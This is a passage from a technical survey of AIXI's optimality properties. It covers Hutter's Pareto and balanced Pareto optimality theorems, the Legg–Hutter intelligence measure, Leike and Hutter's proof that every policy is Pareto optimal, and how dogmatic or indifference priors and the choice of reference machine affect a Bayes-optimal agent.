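The proof works however small the weights are. If a rival did better than AIXI by 0.1 in an environment with a weight of 2^−1000 and matched it everywhere else, the rival's value in the mixture would be higher by 0.1 × 2^−1000. That difference is far too small to matter in practice, but it would still contradict the fact that AIXI maximizes value in the mixture.

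Hutter's proof covers any finite or countable class of environments, "with no conditions at all imposed", and any prior that gives each member a positive weight. It does not depend on programs, simplicity or computability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents Pareto optimality as something AIXI inherits from Bayesian agents in general. An agent could give 99.9% of its prior to a world that rewards only standing still, and divide the rest among all other computable environments. If it maximises its expected reward under that prior, it is Pareto optimal by the same proof, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer AIXI to that agent.

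An undominated policy also need not do best in every environment. In another example from *Universal Intelligence*, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one by one. Saying "yes" wins the note, and saying "no" loses it. After twelve rounds an intelligent player will have learned to say "yes", but in this version of the game, anyone who says "yes" in round 13 is shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. In the ordinary version, the same answer costs $10. Neither player's policy dominates the other's, although most people would recommend the intelligent player's policy in advance.

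Hutter also proved a version of the theorem for discounted rewards that applies at any point in an agent's life. After any history, no rival dominates AIXI in future value. The proof uses the updated weights instead of the original ones, so the comparison covers only environments that the history has not ruled out.

### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter pointed out that, in practice, one might happily accept a small decrease in a few environments for a significant increase in many. If such a trade were available, AIXI would be undominated but hardly optimal. The 2002 paper therefore introduces a stronger condition, called *balanced Pareto optimality*. A policy π meets it if, for every rival π′,

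Σ w(ν) · [V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)] ≥ 0.

In other words, when a rival replaces π, its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses.

AIXI meets the condition. By linearity, the sum equals V(π*, ξ) − V(π′, ξ), which cannot be negative because π* has the highest value in ξ.

The condition puts a limit on how much a rival can gain. Suppose it does worse than AIXI in only one environment, λ, and better in another, η. Its weighted gain in η can be no larger than its weighted loss in λ, so

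gain in η ≤ (w(λ) / w(η)) × loss in λ.

A rival can gain a lot in a complex environment by giving up a little in a simple one, but not the reverse. If λ has a weight of 2^−10 and η, the more complex environment, has a weight of 2^−20, the ratio of the weights is 2^10, or 1,024. A rival that loses 0.0005 in λ can then gain at most 0.0005 × 1,024 = 0.512 in η, while one that loses 0.0005 in η can gain at most about 0.0000005 in λ.

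The bound is loose for complex environments. Values lie between 0 and 1, so no gain can exceed 1. In the first case, the bound therefore excludes nothing once the loss reaches 1/1,024. It is even looser if the rival may lose in many environments at once. If the rival loses at most δ in any of them, Hutter's general bound allows it to gain up to δ / w(η) in environment η. When w(η) is 2^−20, the bound is informative only if δ is below about one in a million.

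Even so, balanced Pareto optimality is much more selective than the plain version. In the table of four policies, A passed the Pareto test, but it fails the balanced test whatever the prior weights, because B or C always has a higher weighted average.

The stronger condition also implies the weaker one when the prior gives every environment positive weight. A rival that does no worse in any environment has zero weighted losses, so its weighted gains must also be zero, and it cannot do better in any environment.

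This extra power comes entirely from the prior in the definition. Rearranging the inequality gives V(π, ξ) ≥ V(π′, ξ) for every π′, which is the condition for being Bayes-optimal from the start. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises V(π, ξ), so it must satisfy this condition. The bound on gains helps show what maximising an average involves, but the theorem provides no independent evidence that AIXI maximises the right average.

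### Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence. They had collected definitions by psychologists and others, and summarised them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this precise, *Universal Intelligence* defines the score of a policy as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · V(π, ν).

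The value V stands for achieving goals, the sum for the wide range of environments, and the weights for Ockham's preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights of some kind, because one cannot divide a fixed total equally among infinitely many environments.

They also had to decide how to weight later rewards. With a constant discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and any such limit is too short for some tasks. They therefore dropped the discount and included only environments in which total reward cannot exceed 1.

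An agent scores higher by doing fairly well in many simple environments than by excelling in one complex environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. If it took a 1,000-bit program to specify chess, perfect play would add at most 2^−1000 to the score. A crude learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

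AIXI has the highest possible score. By linearity, Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ), so a policy has the highest score exactly when V(π, ξ) ≥ V(π′, ξ) for every policy π′. Balanced Pareto optimality is defined by the same inequality. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves the equivalence for any class and prior, as long as the score and the balanced test use the same ones. It also notes that Legg and Hutter's own class was somewhat narrower than AIXI's. "Bayes-optimal", "balanced Pareto optimal" and "maximally intelligent" therefore describe the same property.

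AIXI's top score is not a further point in its favour, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents by intelligence, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the link is not a coincidence.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) also criticize the choice of weights. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they welcome the attempt to measure intelligence by performance across many environments, but know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They accept that simplicity can matter when comparing how much computation algorithms need. A partial answer is that there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so under any prior the environments that need very long programs must together receive very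 little weight. But this doesn't show that an environment with a ten-bit program deserves 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. The objection doesn't affect the plain Pareto theorem, which holds for any positive weights, but it does count against the balanced version and the intelligence score, which depend on the particular weights.

### What Hutter claimed for the result

Hutter made modest claims for Pareto optimality. He called it a necessary condition and offered the balanced version as "more demanding". This agrees with standard decision theory. Dominitz and Manski report that almost all researchers favour eliminating dominated actions, provided that finding them requires no resources. They say the fundamental difficulty is choosing among the remaining actions, and that there is no single best way to do so.

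Hutter expected more of AIXI than Pareto optimality. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls an agent universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no other program could do so in significantly fewer cycles. Its main claim is "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", which Hutter had yet to state precisely or prove. The Pareto theorem gave this claim some support, as did a separate result about long-run performance in restricted classes of environments.

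The survey also considers the view that AIXI is "optimal by construction". On this view, AIXI needs no optimality theorem, because maximising expected reward under a reasonable prior is what "optimal" means. Statisticians take a similar approach to slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown. They assume a prior over the chances, work out which sequence of plays has the highest expected winnings, and widely regard the answer as optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's optimality similarly, saying that other agents may get more reward in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

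The argument then depends on the prior, and Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of prior can make AIXI behave very badly. In the same paper they proved that when the class contains every computable environment, every policy is Pareto optimal in the plain sense, not just AIXI.

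## The 2015 proof that every policy passes

Hutter's theorem left open which policies besides AIXI are Pareto optimal. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments contains every computable one, as the class AIXI was designed for does. An agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is what they call AIXI's "twin sister", which uses the same prior to minimize its expected reward.

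Hutter's pair of environments, in which the first action decides every reward, is a small example of this. The class of all computable environments contains a similar pair for every point at which two policies could choose different actions.

### How the proof works

The theorem applies to AIXI's class and to any larger one. Leike and Hutter assume that each policy specifies a single action after every history, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that rewards of 0 and 1 are both possible. Γ(k) is the sum of the discount factors from step k onwards, so Γ(1) is the sum of all of them.

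The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some policy π′ dominates π.

1. Dominance requires at least one environment in which π′ has a higher value than π. Two policies that always acted alike would have equal values everywhere, so there must be a history that both could produce and after which they act differently. Let h be the shortest such history, and let k − 1 be its length. The policies then part at step k.
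2. Rewards from step k onwards must carry some weight, so Γ(k) is above zero. Otherwise the policies would differ only when rewards no longer counted, and their values would be equal.
3. Now construct an environment μ. For the first k − 1 steps, it returns the percepts recorded in h, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is the one that π takes after h, the reward is 1 at that step and forever after. If the agent takes any other action, the reward is 0 forever.
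4. Both policies produce the history h in μ, so they earn the same rewards up to step k. From then on π earns 1 at every step and π′ earns nothing. Therefore

V(π, μ) − V(π′, μ) = Γ(k) / Γ(1) > 0.

5. A program can compute μ, so μ belongs to the class. But π′ was supposed to do at least as well as π in every environment of the class, which is a contradiction.

Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment" of π. The proof makes no assumption about how well π does anywhere else.

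One buddy environment is enough to rule out every dominator that first differs from π at a given history. If each percept is just a reward of 0 or 1, an agent following π can face one history at step 1, two at step 2 and four at step 3. Seven buddy environments therefore rule out every dominator that differs from π within the first three steps.

### Always pressing left

Suppose an agent has two buttons and receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each press. One policy always presses left. A second policy, the learner, presses left twice. If both rewards are 0, it presses right from step 3 onwards; otherwise it keeps pressing left. The discount factor at step t is (1/2)^t, so the factors add up to 1.

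In an environment where going right always gives a reward of 1 and going left gives none, the first policy gets no reward. The learner gets 1 at every step from the third onward, for a discounted total of 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4.

The two policies first differ after two unrewarded presses of the left button. The buddy environment of "always press left" therefore gives no reward for the first two presses. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the third press is left, and never gives any if the third press is right.

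| Environment | Value of always pressing left | Value of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Right always pays, left never does | 0 | 1/4 |
| Buddy environment of "always press left" | 1/4 | 0 |

Neither policy dominates the other. The gap of 1/4 is the largest possible between two policies that agree for the first two steps, because the remaining steps are worth only 1/4 in total. In general, if a rival outperforms π by some amount in one environment, π outperforms the rival by at least that amount in the buddy environment.

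This buddy environment isn't very strange. Some old engines start only on the third pull of the cord, so a person who gives up after two pulls never starts them.

### Why the environment is computable

The theorem also covers policies that no program could carry out. For example, a policy might press left at step t if the t-th program on some list eventually halts, and right if it runs forever. No program can compute all of these actions, so one might expect the policy's buddy environments to be uncomputable too.

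However, each buddy environment depends only on the policy's action after a single history, so a program for it has to store just k − 1 percepts and one action. With two buttons, there are only two candidates, one that rewards left at step k and one that rewards right. Both are computable, so the class contains both. It may be impossible to find out which of them is the policy's buddy, but the proof relies only on its existence.

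A program for an environment that rewarded the agent for following π at every step would have to compute π indefinitely. Leike and Hutter use such an environment for their dogmatic priors, so their result about those priors is limited to computable policies.

Adding uncomputable environments to the class cannot make any policy fail. To fail, a policy would have to tie with some rival in every original environment and do worse than it in an added one. But two policies that tie in every original environment behave the same way as long as rewards still count, so they also tie in any added environment.

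### Randomised policies

In the table of four policies, A was undominated until the agent could randomise, and then mixtures of B and C dominated it. Here, every policy still passes when the agent can randomise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to policies that assign probabilities to actions. It also shows that the class needs to contain only the environments whose probabilities a program can compute, not those that a program can only approximate from below.

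The following derivation uses a slightly different buddy environment from the one in the thesis. Suppose again that π′ dominates π, but now let both policies randomise. Let h be the shortest history that π could produce after which the two policies assign different probabilities to the next action. They agree before that point, so given the percepts in h, both take the actions in h with the same probability q > 0. Since each policy's probabilities add up to 1, there is some action α that π takes after h with probability p and π′ takes with a lower probability p′.

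The buddy environment returns the percepts in h for the first k − 1 steps. It then pays 1 forever if the agent's first k actions were those in h followed by α, and 0 forever if they were not. The policies have the same expected reward before step k, and afterwards they differ only in how likely they are to have earned the permanent reward. Hence

V(π, μ) − V(π′, μ) = q(p − p′) · Γ(k) / Γ(1) > 0,

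which contradicts the assumption that π′ dominates π.

The environment in the thesis depends only on the action at step k, which is not quite enough for an agent that randomises, because it can reach step k after different sequences of actions. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose between left and right for their first press. The first agent then presses the same button again, and the second presses the other one. Each presses left at step 2 half the time, so they get equal values in an environment where the reward depends only on the second press. If the environment rewards only left followed by left, the first agent has a 50% chance of the reward and the second has none.

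Suppose the learner in the earlier example tosses a fair coin at step 3 instead of switching to right for certain. The policy of always pressing left then leads by 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 in its buddy environment. Critch's agents may also choose a whole policy at random at the start, but this makes no difference either, because an agent can reproduce the same behaviour by randomising at each step.

The mixtures of B and C dominated A because the table had only two environments, and the mixtures did well in both. A larger class includes an environment that gives reward only for taking A's action at the point where a mixture might first act differently from A. A mixture gets less reward than A in that environment because it sometimes takes another action.

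### Removing strange environments

Leike and Hutter point out that their proof already works for a much smaller class than all computable environments. This is relevant to the objection that the full class is too large and that a more realistic one would make the test useful again. A buddy environment is a *finite-state POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process). It is always in one of finitely many states, which the agent may be unable to see. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the next state determines the probabilities of the next percept.

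The buddy environment of "always press left" needs five states: one for the start, one after each of the first two presses, one in which the agent is always rewarded, and one in which it never is. In general, a buddy environment for policies that first differ at step k needs at most k + 2 states.

A limit on the number of states would therefore have little effect. Suppose the class contains exactly the environments with at most 22 states. It still includes all the buddy environments for the first twenty steps. With the discount used above, two policies that agree for twenty steps can differ in value by at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. If one non-randomised policy dominated another in this class, its value could be higher by at most that amount in any environment.

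Every policy would still pass the test if mistakes were reversible, as people's often are, provided that rewards at every step counted. The buddy environment could pay 1 once, at step k, and then treat every agent alike. In the example, this reduces the lead of "always press left" from 1/4 to 1/8, which is still enough to prevent the learner from dominating it. Leike and Hutter need lasting rewards only because they allow discount factors of zero, so the reward at step k might not count.

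### Two-armed bandits

Some policies do fail the test if rewards cannot depend on the history. In a *two-armed bandit*, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability a, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability b, and otherwise the reward is 0. The probabilities are fixed, but the agent doesn't know them. The buddy environment above is not a bandit, because the same button can give 0 at step 2 and then be certain to give 1 at step 3.

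Even in this class, the policy of always pulling arm 1 passes. When arm 1 pays with probability 0.9 and arm 2 never pays, any policy that might pull arm 2 has a lower value. For example, a learner that tries arm 2 once, at step 2, gives up 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225. If the probabilities are swapped, always pulling arm 1 earns nothing, but it still passes the test.

Because arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 rather than 1, a policy that switches arms only after a failure will sometimes switch, and will therefore do worse than always pulling arm 1. If arm 1 never failed, the two policies would tie because neither would ever switch.

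Other policies fail the test in this class. Suppose two agents each try arm 1, then arm 2, and stay with one arm from step 3 onwards. If exactly one arm gave a reward in the trial, the sensible agent stays with it and the perverse agent stays with the other. If both arms or neither gave a reward, both agents choose arm 1.

A short calculation shows that the sensible policy dominates the perverse one. With probability a(1 − b), only arm 1 paid, and the sensible agent then expects a per pull instead of b. With probability (1 − a)b, only arm 2 paid, and it expects b instead of a. Its average advantage per pull is

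a(1 − b)(a − b) + (1 − a)b(b − a) = (a − b)².

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the arms differ. Since the steps from the third onwards are worth 1/4 in total, the sensible policy leads by (a − b)²/4. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0, the lead is about 0.2.

The perverse policy passes if the class contains every computable environment, because some of those environments reward it. For example, if the arms were two fruit trees, the one just picked might be bare and the other about to ripen.

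Statisticians studied dominance in bandits long before Leike and Hutter. In *Some Remarks on the Two-Armed Bandit*, Fabius and Van Zwet (1970) proved that an experimenter dividing a fixed number of trials between two arms has an undominated strategy that is minimax and treats the arms symmetrically. They thought the algebra for finding minimax strategies was probably prohibitive for as few as five trials.

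### What the class has to exclude

As the bandits illustrate, a policy fails the test only if some rival does better in at least one environment of the class and no worse in any of the others.

Always pulling arm 1 would not be Pareto optimal if the class included only bandits in which arm 2 gives rewards at least as often as arm 1, and in some of them more often, because always pulling arm 2 would dominate it. Similarly, if the left button never gives a reward and the right button always does, in every environment in the class, then always pressing right dominates every policy that would press left in at least one environment. A policy that presses left only at step 1 loses 1/2.

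In this last case, no environment in the class rewards pressing left, so it would be a mistake in all of them, even if the class included infinitely many environments that differed in everything the agent sees.

The test therefore depends on prior knowledge about which environments are possible. The case against the perverse bandit policy holds only if each arm's chance of paying stays the same, which is reasonable to assume of a slot machine but not of a fruit tree. Hutter, however, wanted AIXI to assume as little as possible about its surroundings, and a class of environments broad enough for that includes all the ones that bad policies need to pass the test.

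The Pareto test doesn't depend on how probable an environment is, so buddy environments count fully even if they are too unlikely to matter. Giving them less influence requires putting weights on environments, and the comparison is then no longer the plain Pareto test.

### What Leike and Hutter concluded

Leike and Hutter conclude that Pareto optimality "is not a useful criterion for optimality", and they label it "trivial" in their table of proposed standards. In the abstract, they make the broader claim that the paper "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI", but that also depends on their results about priors. The Pareto theorem doesn't contradict Hutter's 2002 proof, but in a class this broad every agent meets his necessary condition, so meeting it is no evidence in AIXI's favour.

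In his thesis, Leike describes Pareto optimality as "always satisfied" and uses this result, along with those about priors, to challenge Hutter's expectation that AIXI would prove universally optimal. Leike writes that, until somebody offers new arguments, AIXI should count as a "relative" theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of prior. He ends the chapter by asking what a good optimality criterion would be, and leaves the question open.

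The theorem does not seem to be in dispute, but some later descriptions of AIXI omit it. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as Pareto optimal without adding that every other policy is too in the class of all semicomputable environments, which the paper gives as an example. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results". The same passage cites Leike and Hutter on the damage a bad prior can do, but not on Pareto optimality.

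In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hutter, Quarel and Catt call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Leike and Hutter had allowed in 2015 that AIXI might still be a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of universal computer. Pareto optimality cannot justify calling AIXI a gold standard, because every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

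## Why weighting the environments does not settle the matter

Hutter's stronger condition, balanced Pareto optimality, weights gains and losses by the prior, so improbable buddy environments have very little influence. For any given prior, only the Bayes-optimal policies satisfy the condition.

The prior then determines which policies those are, and most of the 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter is about how much difference it makes. AIXI may use any universal prior, and even the standard weights depend on the *reference machine*, the general-purpose computer that runs the programs. An environment with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another. *Universal Intelligence* concedes that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, but also lists independence from subjective criteria as a merit of the Legg–Hutter score.

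### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and use them to define an environment ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent does anything else, every reward is 0 from then on. Because π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments.

The *dogmatic prior* combines the two. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

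ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition permits, and only their ratio of 100 to 1 affects the agent's choices. Scaled to add up to 1, they are about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and is considering its next action. If it continues with π, then ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so it expects whatever ξ predicts for π. The theorem covers all cases in which this is more than 0.01. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so departing is worth at most

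0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.

Obeying is therefore the only optimal choice.

For example, let π be the policy of always pressing left. In the real environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 about one time in ten, and the right button always gives a reward of 1. Once the agent has learned how often left gives a reward, its expected reward is about 0.1 for continuing to press left and at most 0.0099 for trying right. If its estimate for left never dropped below 0.01 along the way, it presses left forever and gets about a tenth of the reward it could.

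An agent that follows π never gets evidence against ν. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they gave different probabilities to what happened, and ν and ξ give the same probability to everything such an agent can see. Odds of 100 to 1 at the start are still 100 to 1 after a million steps. Pressing the right button once would settle the question, because ν rules out any reward after a departure from π, but the agent expects to lose nearly all its future reward if it does so.

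A pure predictor observes the next digit whatever it guesses. Even if it starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis that specifies every digit in advance, it can drop the hypothesis at the first wrong digit. Changing the reference machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors to Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

The agent can abandon π if its prospects become bad enough, but how long this takes depends on ε. Suppose it judged the left button by Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of a reward after n failures in a row at 1/(n + 2). It would need about a hundred unrewarded presses to lower its estimate to one in a hundred, and about a billion to lower it to one in a billion. AIXI would probably give up sooner, since the hypothesis that the left button never gives a reward has a very short program. Even so, with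 a small enough ε, an occasional reward could keep it pressing the button.

The dogmatic prior has full support, because every environment keeps at least 0.005 times its old, positive weight. In the table of four policies, full support prevented a dominated policy from being Bayes-optimal. Here it rules out no policies, because none are dominated.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* avoids a possible objection to treating the mixture ξ as an environment in its own right. It instead gives every environment a twin, which behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives 0 reward after any departure. With ε = 0.01, the twin takes 99% of the original's weight, and the agent follows π just as closely.

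### How far the scores can move

With a small enough ε, a dogmatic prior makes AIXI achieve almost the same value as π in every environment, even an incomputable one. If the discount factor again halves at each step, two policies that agree for ten steps differ in value by less than 0.001. If the only percepts are rewards of 0 or 1, an agent following π can face 1,023 different histories when choosing its first ten actions. After each of these histories, π has positive value under ξ, because some environments that give reward always remain possible. Setting ε below the smallest of these 1,023 values makes AIXI follow π for all ten steps.

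Dogmatic priors produce versions of AIXI with almost the lowest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence. The policy that minimises expected reward has the lowest score, but no program can carry it out in full. A program can, however, store that policy's first ten actions for every possible history and press left from then on. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this program scores within about 0.002 of the minimum under the original prior, but is still Bayes-optimal under its own prior.

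The reverse can also happen, with an ordinary AIXI and a rigged measure. Whatever action AIXI takes first, some environment gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of, say, 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 among all environments in the usual proportions. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Replacing AIXI with such a policy brings a net weighted gain of at least 0.98, so AIXI fails the balanced test badly.

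Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. If doing nothing counts as an action, a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing makes AIXI do nothing for as long as its actions matter to its score. AIXI has the maximum score under that prior, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high.

An agent has a finite lifetime if rewards stop counting after some fixed step. Every deterministic policy for such an agent is exactly optimal, rather than almost optimal, under some universal prior, and is the only optimal policy under that prior, at least after the histories it could itself produce. Every policy passes the plain Pareto test, whatever the agent's lifetime. Few policies may pass the balanced test for a given prior, but if the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy passes it for some universal prior.

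Leike and Hutter also ask whether AIXI at least succeeds at easy tasks. In one task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. Suppose every digit is 1 and π outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Then π is right one time in three, whereas random guessing is right half the time. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π does no better than π. It would soon learn that the next digit is 1, but it would still output 0 two times out of three.

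An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception. Leike and Hutter call it so "hedonistic" that no threat of hell can deter it. On the steps where π is wrong, the agent comes to expect no reward from obeying π, so even a small chance of a reward is enough to make it deviate.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. If the agent chooses between two buttons, they alter the reference machine so that it reads the first m bits of each program as instructions for swapping the buttons. For example, a 1 in third place makes left count as right at step 3. The machine then runs the rest of the program as usual.

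If the lifetime is two steps, every ordinary program comes in four versions, beginning with 00, 01, 10 and 11. All four have the same length and therefore the same weight. Whichever two actions the agent chooses, the original program receives left-left in one version, left-right in another, and so on. The agent therefore expects the same rewards from every policy. A lifetime of twenty steps requires 2^20, or about a million, versions of each program.

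Under this prior, every policy is Bayes-optimal and therefore balanced Pareto optimal. So the weighted test, like the plain one, excludes no policy, even though the prior gives every environment positive weight. Each lifetime m needs its own prior, because an agent that lives longer than m steps can prefer some of its later actions to others.

### Whether such priors are unnatural

These priors are hard to rule out on principle, even if nobody would choose them except to cause trouble. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them "should be considered unnatural", but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without simply listing the ones that give bad results.

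One proposal, going back to Hutter, uses the length of a *compiler*, the extra code needed to run one machine's programs on another. If two machines have short compilers for each other, no environment is much simpler on one than on the other. Leike's thesis gives upper bounds on compiler length for three altered machines, leaving out constants that depend on encoding details.

| Altered machine | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on it | Extra bits to run it on the ordinary machine |
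|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | 7 if ε = 0.01 | Enough to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε |
| Indifference | m, the lifetime in steps | Enough to describe the ordinary machine and m |
| Gödel | 0 | Enough to describe the ordinary machine and the axioms of arithmetic |

A limit on compiler length would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a million steps would need a million bits. It would also exclude dogmas about very complicated policies, but it does little against dogmas about simple ones. For a policy π such as "always press left", which takes very little code to describe, a dogma with ε = 0.01 needs only about seven more bits, since −log₂ 0.01 is about 6.6. With ε = 0.5, one bit is enough, and the agent then sticks to π whenever it expects more than half the maximum reward from it, although a better policy may be available.

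The Gödel machine leaves AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, with no program to follow, without changing the weights. AIXItl follows a program only after finding a proof that the program never overstates its own value. Unlike the ordinary machine, the Gödel machine also searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and would report an impossible value if it found one. Assuming the axioms are consistent, it never does, so its results are identical to the ordinary machine's. But the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so AIXItl never finds the proof it needs.

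Compiler length also depends on the machine from which it is measured. Someone who started with the dogmatic machine would find it natural, because it is zero bits away from itself, even if it is seven bits away from an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter point out that the proposal only moves the choice to another reference machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to avoid this regress by rating each machine by how easily the others can imitate it. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. His example of a bad machine prints a particular string of a million random digits when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it passes the rest to an ordinary machine. The bad machine can therefore imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit of input, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one.

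To turn this into a measure, he considered a random walk between machines. Each step feeds the current machine one random bit and moves to the machine that results, which is waiting for the rest of its input. If a long walk spent a stable share of its time at each universal machine, that share could serve as the machine's naturalness.

Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed a chain of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, the third three, and so on. If all the bits that a machine reads are 0, the walk returns to an ordinary machine; otherwise it moves on to the next machine in the chain. The chance of never returning is

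1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk can therefore get lost in the chain for good, and in the long run the share of every machine is zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but we have to choose which set to use. Müller showed that relabelling the outputs of all the machines in a suitable set gives another suitable set. He compares this to describing a box of gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities, or their velocities first. Both orders are legitimate encodings, but they can give the same state different complexities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason.

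*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is slightly more hopeful. It notes that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing an encoding, and suggests that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine. Müller's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns criteria that treat every relabelling alike, and people may have good reasons for preferring one encoding to another. But those reasons would then be part of the case for AIXI and would need defending.

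Some experimental evidence also supports ordinary choices of reference machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness sampled random programs from a simple reference machine and used them as test environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They acknowledge that this is only one data point, but are somewhat reassured that it was the first machine they tried. The experiment suggests that a disastrous machine is easy to avoid, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing between two reasonable machines that rank agents differently.

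A formal requirement can exclude at least some bad priors. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proposes that if one agent treats rewards as another treats punishments, and vice versa, their scores should be exact opposites. A policy that ignores rewards, such as doing nothing, behaves the same when rewards and punishments are swapped, so under a symmetric prior it must score exactly in the middle and can't come near the top.

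Requiring a prior to be symmetric still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing it. Suppose the first reward in one environment is 1, after which pressing right brings 1 forever and pressing left brings 0 forever. In its mirror image, the first reward is 0, after which pressing right brings 0 forever and pressing left brings 1 forever. A prior that splits nearly all its weight equally between these two environments is symmetric if it also treats the rest symmetrically. It favours the policy of pressing right after a 1 and left after a 0. Swapping the buttons in both environments gives another symmetric prior, which favours the opposite policy. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) offers symmetry as a candidate answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what makes a machine desirable, but describes such properties as "elusive".

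The 2021 paper also suggests that the score's dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, a score based on a machine on which chess environments have short programs would measure chess intelligence. This is a sensible use of the score, but it means there is no longer a single ranking of agents.

Some descriptions of AIXI still present its prior as settled. *From AGI to ASI* says that favouring simple environments is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. Those principles may justify giving more weight to shorter programs, but they don't determine which language to write them in. On the dogmatic machine, the environment that punishes disobedience has a very short program, so an agent with the dogmatic prior also favours simplicity.

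### Correcting a bad prior by training

Another reply is that priors can be bad but experience can correct them. According to *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an online defence of the theory, Leike and Hutter's result shows only that the choice of machine encodes some knowledge. AIXI refuses to explore when it judges the risk too great, which the essay calls "a reasonable feature not a bug". People can correct any mistaken beliefs AIXI has by giving it a record of suitable interactions, instead of leaving it to learn for itself what its actions do.

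The point about caution seems right. Somebody who is almost certain that a button is deadly shouldn't press it to check, and if the belief is absurd, the fault lies in the belief. But an agent can therefore maximise expected reward flawlessly and still behave absurdly. Balanced Pareto optimality can't be used to detect the fault, because it is defined relative to a given prior.

Training would fix the agent that always presses left. If an operator overrode its controls and pressed right once, the reward of 1 would rule out ν, and the agent would rely on ξ from then on. One might therefore hope that a long enough learning phase would lead agents with different universal priors to similar beliefs, and that only absurd priors would require an extremely long phase.

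However, it is hard to know when the phase has been long enough. Suppose the operator plans to train the agent for N steps. A slightly different environment copies ξ for the first N steps, whatever anyone presses, and only then begins to punish departures from π. Training can't produce evidence against this environment, so the odds are still 100 to 1 when training ends. Increasing N doesn't help in general, because for every N there is a universal prior with this defect. The environment need not be complicated even when N is enormous, because many enormous numbers have short descriptions.

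Some mistaken beliefs concern actions that no operator would want to test. An agent might give a high weight to an environment that is just like the real world, except that wonderful things happen if somebody destroys the sun. Safe training could not refute this belief, and the agent might act on it later. Here the bad prior leads to too much exploration, so a general rule to explore more would make the problem worse.

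An agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to. A learning phase makes the difference only for priors that start out badly but that a known amount of safe experience would correct. To rely on training, one would have to show that the agent's prior is one of these, which again requires a way to tell acceptable priors from unacceptable ones.

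## Other standards for universal agents, 2002 to 2026

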